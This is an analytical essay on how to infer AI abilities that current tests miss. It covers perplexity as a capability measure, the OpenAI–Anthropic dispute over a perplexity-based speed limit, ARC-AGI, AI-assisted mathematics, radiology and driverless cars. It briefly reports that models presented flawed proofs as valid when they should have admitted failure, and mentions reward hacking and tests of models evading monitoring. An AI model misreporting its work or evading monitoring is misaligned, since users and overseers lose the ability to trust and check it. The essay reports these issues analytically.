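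| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

This order is not what we would expect if ease of grading determined how well AI does. Agents do worst on code that serves models, even though a program can check much of it, including whether it gives the right outputs and how fast it runs. They succeed at 69% of communication tasks, which have no answer key. The kinds of work probably also differ in length and in how much damage a mistake does, and a researcher may accept an adequate summary more readily than an adequate piece of core software. An average success rate therefore hides a 54-point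 spread between kinds of work, but that spread is poor evidence that AI fails specifically at work that is hard to check.

OpenAI's researchers describe judgement as a weakness of AI. They believe they are still better at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. iXBT reports that they credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some specialists in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. One researcher was not at all confident that the human advantage would last.

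### Gains beyond the training

The best evidence that skill spreads comes from tasks that developers had little reason to train for. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game and do well in rare programming languages, and Epoch AI concludes from this that AI's reasoning is already quite flexible. It says reinforcement learning may have passed a threshold beyond which models get better at everything at once, much as GPT-3 could suddenly do many tasks that nobody had trained it for, but it doesn't claim that it has.

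In a more recent example, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained the model to do, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from its predecessor's 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, up from its predecessor's 56.3%.

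Converting the scores to odds accounts for their different starting points. The odds of success rose almost fivefold on the robot test and 1.8-fold on the programming test, so the model improved more in the field that seems further from its main training. "Never explicitly trained" is a loose description, though, because Anthropic may have trained the model on other robot tasks or on understanding images, and either would help.

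All three results are only weak evidence about work that is hard to grade, because a program can check whether a puzzle is solved, rebuilt software runs or a simulated robot has finished its task. Models might transfer careful reasoning to any field where an attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and still be poor at noticing that a research plan isn't worth pursuing. Epoch AI's staff could provide the missing comparison by grading later models on the same hand-graded tasks to the same standard. If scores rose about as fast as expected from the index, the gap of late 2026 would mostly mean that progress on these tasks comes later.

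## What falling prediction error says about abilities

Measuring prediction error requires no grading, because the text itself contains the right answer. The measure can also be applied to any subject people write about, such as law or management, including many that automatic tests barely cover. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using it to compare developers' models and to set common limits on how powerful those models become.

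### How to calculate it

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. For a text of *N* tokens, the prediction error is

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, one with 50% adds 0.7, and one with 5% adds 3. Researchers use text they have held out of training, so that a model can't do well just by having memorized it.

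Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error, *e<sup>L</sup>*. An error of 1.70 gives a perplexity of about 5.47, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. An error of 1.65 gives about 5.21. OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is *L*.

Prediction error usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, *C*, roughly according to

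$$L=E+\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *E* is the part of the prediction error that no model could remove, and *A* and *α* are constants. If the removable part starts at 0.50 and shrinks by a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute, it falls to 0.45 and then to 0.405. A benchmark score might stay at zero through the same increases and then rise sharply.

Prediction error also supports comparisons over longer periods than most benchmarks could. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

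### One token in a thousand

An average over all text can hide a large change in one ability. Suppose an ability affects only one token in a thousand, for example where a proof needs a new idea. If a model's error on those tokens falls from 3 to 1, the probability it gives to the right token rises from 5% to 37%. This lowers the average error by only 0.002.

The same fall could come from the model becoming very slightly better at everything, for instance by giving the right token a probability of 50.1% instead of 50%. The model could also get worse at the rare ability while its average error falls. If its error on the rare tokens rises from 1 back to 3 and its error on all other text falls by 0.003, the average still falls by about 0.001.

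Rare tokens may matter a great deal in practice, but average prediction error gives every token the same weight. For example, a research plan can be fluent and sensible for ten pages and still depend on one bad decision that takes up only a few tokens.

### From prediction error to task scores

The idea that some abilities are "emergent", appearing suddenly as models grow, comes mostly from research by Jason Wei and colleagues around 2022. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. If a test gives credit only when a whole answer of *k* tokens is right, the chance of success is *e<sup>−kL</sup>*, where *L* here is the average error on the answer's own tokens.

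| Error per token of the answer | Chance of getting a 1-token answer right | Chance of getting a 20-token answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 82% |

The model improves steadily in every row, but a test with long answers shows no improvement and then a sudden jump. This criticism explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because a user who needs the whole answer does experience a jump. It also suggests anticipating jumps by measuring prediction error on the answers themselves instead of relying on the average over all text.

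In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small models, used them to predict a larger model's error on the correct answers to each task, and converted that error into a predicted score. For two larger models, the predictions came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tasks. On four other tasks, they missed by 6.9 points on average.

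*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published results on 46 tasks and found that only 39% had scores that improved predictably as prediction error fell. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse or followed no clear pattern. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could also change the relation completely. The share of predictable tasks could well be higher for large models, because the models studied were small by today's standards and weak models guess on many tasks, which hides any relation that might appear later. Still, a forecaster needs a task-specific reason to assume that a given task will follow the average.

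### OpenAI's record

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for the measure. He describes pretraining as the source of a model's abilities, and methods such as prompting and reinforcement learning as ways to bring them out. He supports this with OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out part of the company's code. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

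| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also says it wasn't clear beforehand that the earlier abilities would appear at those values. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the chart. The table therefore supports the claim that new abilities tend to come with a large fall in error. It doesn't help predict which ability comes next, because OpenAI matched the abilities to the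 values afterwards.

Even the mathematics result may not have come from the lower error. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that everything about these models has been improving over time, so almost any two measures will be correlated. A fair test would give the same later training to two base models with different errors.

Prediction error also did not reflect most of the progress in AI over one long period. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz notes, and OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from training after the pretraining stage. During those years, reasoning models arrived and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast.

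### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Average prediction error per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's errors on a 1,000-character passage add up to 250. The average is 1.00 if the passage is split into 250 tokens and 0.83 if it is split into 300. The predictions are equally good, but the averages differ by 0.17, which is more than OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.91 to 0.76.

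OpenAI switched to a different way of splitting text into tokens with GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new vocabulary is larger, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which would make progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o look too small. The switch wouldn't explain changes in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again. The philosopher Toby Ord separately worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because the held-out data set is small.

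Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, split into tokens the same way, and got an error of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For developers who split text differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested reporting the error per byte instead of per token.

Changing the unit doesn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, even if it is no better at anything else. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data made their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of recipes and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The models had learned from different data, so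 their errors on one fixed text weren't comparable, and Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times as efficient. They tested only small training runs, but if data matters as much in large ones, part of any fall in error on code may come from the developer collecting more good code.

Equal falls in prediction error don't represent equal gains in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction error to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. The problem is worse because the lowest possible error is unknown, and the range left above it shrinks as models improve. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable error if the lowest possible error is 0.30, but 38% if it is 0.60. OpenAI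 expects the curve to flatten near the lowest possible error while each small fall brings a larger gain in intelligence, so a flattening curve wouldn't show that AI progress was slowing.

### The acceleration of 2026

The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. More computing power alone would not normally cause this acceleration, because under the usual formula each tenfold increase reduces the error by less than the one before.

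One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks METR should have considered a more ordinary one. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas that had piled up, and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

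OpenAI largely agrees with gw. It attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model, the fall averaged about 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate and about a quarter of the later one. If the recent pace is partly due to a backlog clearing, it should slow again.

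Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI's models would reach 0.70 in under five months at the rate since February, about a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4, and nearly three years at the old rate. Even a forecaster who predicted the date correctly would not know what the models could do at 0.70.

### A limit based on perplexity

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and suggests using it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

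Perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on computing power, because it also falls when developers find better methods. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, many of them far fewer. A compute limit at that level would not have applied to those models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called prediction error an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. Kaplan's main objection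 is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and IT之家 reports the results.

| Model | Prediction error | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in prediction error but by 22 points on the index. A prediction-error limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was considerably more able. The pattern is similar but smaller among Anthropic's models: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same error but scored 130, 133 and 140.

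Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and one pair in the table supports OpenAI. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and the one with the lower prediction error scored 10 points higher. Prediction error may therefore work fairly well for comparing models with similar later training, but it fails when that training changes, as it did in 2024.

OpenAI also acknowledges this weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The two companies disagree about how much this matters for a limit on pretraining. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining has already created, such a limit will eventually limit all of a model's abilities. But OpenAI was still getting large gains from base models of about GPT-4's quality almost three years later, so this could take a long time.

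Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. Under a limit, they might want a high error instead of the usual low one, and could perhaps get it by leaving out training text that resembles the test. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, so the two proposals are closer than the headlines suggested.

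### What a large fall implies

A large fall in average prediction error can't come from one or two rare skills alone. In the example of one token in a thousand, the model's error on the rare tokens was 3, so even perfect predictions there would have lowered the average by only 0.003. OpenAI's fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 50 times that, so it must reflect better predictions across much of the test text. If the test text and the way of splitting it stay the same, a fall that large is strong evidence that the base model has improved broadly at predicting that kind of text. Broad improvement in prediction has generally made models more able, so a forecaster can reasonably expect gains on many tasks, including some that nobody has tested.

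The same arithmetic provides almost no information about a named ability. With a fall of 0.15, the error on the rare tokens could have dropped from 3 to nearly zero, stayed at 3 or risen. To find out which happened, a researcher would have to collect text in which the ability decides what comes next, measure the error on those passages alone, and check that existing models with lower error there also do better work. This is feasible for proofs or software repairs, which people write down in full, but much harder for running a research group, because most of the decisions are never written down.

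## How earlier inferences about missing abilities turned out

People have been guessing at AI's untested abilities for decades, so we can now check some of the guesses. Some people inferred from a poor score that AI lacked an ability and would continue to lack it, while others inferred from a good score that AI had other abilities too, or soon would. Both groups have been badly wrong at times.

### The ARC-AGI tests

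François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure the ability to pick up a new skill from very little experience, which he thought other tests missed. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. Because o3 did very well on mathematics and science questions, it was reasonable to infer that the puzzles measured a separate ability on which models had made little progress.

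Models soon improved a lot on it. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in late 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games instead of grids. Players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so inefficient exploration lowers it. R&D World reported a best early score of 0.5%. The table also includes later results from ARC Prize and OpenAI.

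| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Some of the missing ability turned out to be a matter of software settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard set-up threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest moves as well. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.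 (People can solve all the games, as ARC Prize often points out, but a typical person doesn't get full marks.)

The 7.8% score made the model look much further behind people at learning than it was. But settings don't explain the whole rise, because scores on the standard set-up also went from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

It is harder to tell whether models gained the general ability or developers learned to train for the test. A developer can write thousands of similar games for a model to practise on, even if the real test games are secret. We would expect such practice to bring rapid progress after each new version of the test. We would also expect this if a general ability were improving quickly, because test makers choose tasks that current models fail.

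ARC Prize wrongly predicted that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more actions than people. It reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, with the adapted set-up, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The model also invented a compact notation to track each game's rules and its own plans, which looks more like working out a game than recalling a similar one.

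Tests of the same ability by other groups would be better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended but has a well-known predecessor. As of August 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out, models had improved little or not at all with repetition in Epoch AI's board-game test. If the newer models do improve with repetition on that test, the ability is probably fairly general. For now, the claim that AI can't efficiently learn an unfamiliar game has failed, but it's still an open question whether AI can learn new skills as efficiently as people. ARC Prize notes that its games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, and it doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

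### Open problems in mathematics

Until recently, many mathematicians thought language models couldn't solve research problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalls a conference where 80% of the mathematicians thought scaled-up language models could never solve open problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet in March 2025 against AI writing a paper good enough for a prestigious journal, and had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

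These doubts were based on what models could do at the time. In the 2025 dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski reported that when he asked models to prove a new theorem, they usually made a basic logical error, often by assuming what they were supposed to prove. Newer models made the same errors in places where they were harder to spot. Demski thought the models understood proof well enough, though these errors could suggest otherwise. He thought their training pushed them to give users what they asked for when they should have admitted failure, and he expected better training to fix this.

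The problems were then solved very quickly. In August 2026, METR checked several well-known lists of open problems, including the Hilbert and Millennium lists, and found three that had been solved with AI that year. By early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Problems were ranked by how often papers mention them, which is a rough guide to importance.

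On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The inference that AI lacked the ability to do research mathematics was therefore badly wrong. Bubeck's mathematicians might reply that they had doubted only that larger versions of the old models could do it, and that reinforcement learning has changed how models are trained. That would make their statement defensible, but a forecast based on it would still have been wrong.

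Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, raised a more modest doubt, writing that AI's results were generally either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. A counterexample can be easier to find by brute search than a general proof. But djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, classed a similar share, 21%, of the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6 as counterexamples. Schneier's point about known techniques has held up better, and it bears on predictions that Benson-Tilsen made before any of these results.

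### Three predictions about language models

Benson-Tilsen predicted in an online comment, and again in 2025, that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match current models with 300 times less training data. Those years aren't over, so the predictions can't be confirmed yet, though they could already have been proven wrong.

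The results of 2026 are limited evidence about the first prediction, because it concerns new concepts and OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems that people had already posed. Many mathematicians see the same distinction. Nicholas Williams pointed out in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. In an open letter in September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, warned that AI companies might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports.

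Judgements of how original the proofs are vary a good deal. One paper in the October release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that ruled out a quarter of the region where exceptions could have been. It introduced a new sieve, a method for counting numbers such as primes, but described its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one reader who thought there was nothing much original in it. But Roman Sauer, who found a favorite trick of his in two of OpenAI's solutions to problems that had almost nothing in common, called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Applying a known trick where nobody had thought to use it takes real skill, and a lot of good human mathematics consists of doing so, but it isn't quite the ability Benson-Tilsen said would be missing.

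The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler problem. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The proof is 17 million lines of checked code, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof may contain a concept that mathematicians will find as interesting as their own, but nobody has identified one yet.

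The first prediction hasn't clearly failed, but 2026 hardly tested it. A fair test would be to let models choose their own questions and then check whether mathematicians adopted the resulting definitions. That could take a long time. In an interview, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed conceptual breakthroughs whose value took up to a century to become clear.

Whether Benson-Tilsen's second prediction has failed depends on what "insightful science" means. If mathematics counts as science, it probably has. OpenAI's model worked without human help, using on average about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro user can buy, and experts found insight in some of its proofs. There is less evidence against the prediction outside mathematics. AI agents that spent six days on open-ended AI research wrote papers that experts rejected. The prediction would be easier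 to judge if Benson-Tilsen had said which fields counted and who would decide.

The third prediction appears to be untested. Benson-Tilsen later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data. He meant that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40 wouldn't match the leading models of 2025. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the model would learn from 2 billion words. If a leading model learned from 15 trillion words, that would be 7,500 times less data. A developer could therefore meet the 300-fold target and still be far from refuting what he meant.

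The mathematics results also show how long an ability can go unnoticed. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public, to reproduce the result. Knowing that a disproof exists is a big hint, so the public model might not have found it unaided. But as with the ARC-AGI settings, the ability may have seemed missing partly because testers hadn't tried hard enough to find it.

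### From hard problems to general ability

People have also made the opposite inference, that an AI with enough mathematical ability would have all other human abilities too. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark that AI had passed. Patel says in *Grant Sanderson* that this answer turned out to be right. OpenAI and Google DeepMind's models reached gold-medal level in July 2025, but they still couldn't do a great deal of ordinary work.

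The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls a similar expectation about harder problems in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). Twenty years ago, he writes, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI started solving the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Yet only three days before Alpöge's announcement, Epoch AI reported that no model met its standard for employees. Epoch hadn't tested the internal models that Alpöge used, so the comparison is loose. Still, hardly anyone in 2006 would have expected an AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis while public models from the same company struggled with a research group's daily tasks.

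Aaronson has no patience with people who respond to each success by naming another feat that would really impress them. His complaint is fair when they deny ever having doubted that AI could achieve the first feat. But someone can admit to having been wrong about mathematics and still ask for separate evidence that AI can run a research group, and the olympiad case is a reason to ask for it.

### Radiologists

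In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Inside Story quotes him as saying it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then adding that it might take ten. Researchers at the time had measured AI's image recognition, which was improving fast. Hinton inferred that AI would soon outdo radiologists, and his advice about training assumed that reading images was nearly the whole job.

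The ten years have passed, and radiologists are doing well. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to about 400, and the American College of Radiology expects the number of US radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune.

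Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction about radiologists had been too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was closer on image analysis than his reputation suggests, since Knowable Magazine describes AI as matching or exceeding physicians' performance there. But progress in image recognition was little evidence about whether AI could do radiologists' other work, which includes advising surgeons, talking to patients, and deciding what unusual tissue means given a patient's medical history.

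Employment is a poor measure of what AI can do, though. Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. Each case then takes 80% of the time it used to, so hospitals need as many radiologists as before if the number of cases rises by 25%. An aging population and cheaper scans could easily cause that increase. At Mayo, one tool already saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The growth in jobs therefore refutes the advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show that AI failed to learn the parts of the job Hinton had in mind.

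### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Enthusiasts had expected driverless cars much earlier, and the long delays that Newman described could easily be mistaken for a sign that some essential ability was missing. The long wait fits Moravec's paradox.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune report of November 2026, cites the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This lower crash rate may not mean that the cars drive better than people in general. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt and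 nothing was hit, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year.

An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose human drivers would have had 270 injury crashes over those miles, so Waymo's cars had about 49. Suppose also that an unusual situation comes up once every 10 million miles, the cars get it wrong every time, and one mistake in ten injures somebody. The cars would then make 27 mistakes, which would account for about three of the 49 crashes. Fixing the problem completely would raise the cars' safety advantage from 82% to 83%. A car could therefore lack an ability entirely with little effect on its average crash rate.

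Whether the missing ability matters depends on the decision being made. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver in a city, average performance is the right measure, and a rare blunder at a roadblock is a minor drawback. A regulator deciding whether to allow thousands of cars with the same software onto freeways has more reason to worry, because the cars may all make the same mistake on the same day.

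### Which cases people remember

We can't work out how often each kind of inference fails by counting cases like these, because they aren't a random sample. People still talk about Hinton's forecast because it was confident and wrong. Suppose 80 out of 100 inferences came true, and people remember half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes. They would remember ten failures and four successes, and would conclude from memory that about 70% of such inferences fail, when the true figure is 20%.

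A claim that AI lacks an ability is at a further disadvantage if it has no deadline, because a single success can refute it at any time but years of failure can't confirm it. The list of refuted claims can therefore only grow. Litt's bet and Benson-Tilsen's "next few years" are more useful than most because they have time limits, so they can also turn out to be right.

The published successes are a selected sample too. OpenAI tried its model on 4,000 problems and included 372 in its October release. The model fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems tried. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, and a list of them would be a better guide to which abilities are still missing than more proofs would.

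The cases are still good enough to reject two simple rules. An ability that models lack on today's tests may arrive within months, as happened with ARC-AGI-3. And a model that succeeds at a task only very capable people can do may still lack those people's other abilities. The cases also fit a third rule fairly well, that doubters are usually wrong about work a program can check and usually right about work it can't, but they would partly fit it even if it were false. A computer-checked proof can refute a doubter at once, whereas doubts about whether AI can form interesting concepts or judge a research plan may go unrefuted for years because people can't agree on how to score the results.

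## Ways to estimate abilities that no current test covers

Few evaluators measure judgement or originality directly, but a forecaster can estimate such abilities from a description of what the work requires, scores on other tests, or a record of AI's mistakes so far. Each method depends on an assumption that could fail for the abilities that matter most.

### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") rates tasks as well as models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) defines 18 scales for what a task demands. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and its "volume", roughly how long a competent person would need.

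Each scale runs from 0 (the task doesn't need this ability) to 5 or more, with a written description and three examples for every level. In a well-known test of false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking, and the person taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings.

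They then tested 15 models on the questions. To measure how well a model handles level 3 logic, for example, they used only questions rated 3 for logic and no higher than 3 for anything else, so that other demands were less likely to cause failures. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is too low.

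Factor analysis can't detect an ability that every current model lacks, as the ADeLe Team points out, but a scale defined in advance can include it. Ratings on such scales also allow predictions about tasks that no model has tried. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured its success by AUROC. If we pick at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first one better odds. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table compares this program with two others that worked from the text of the questions.

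| What the program had not seen before | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

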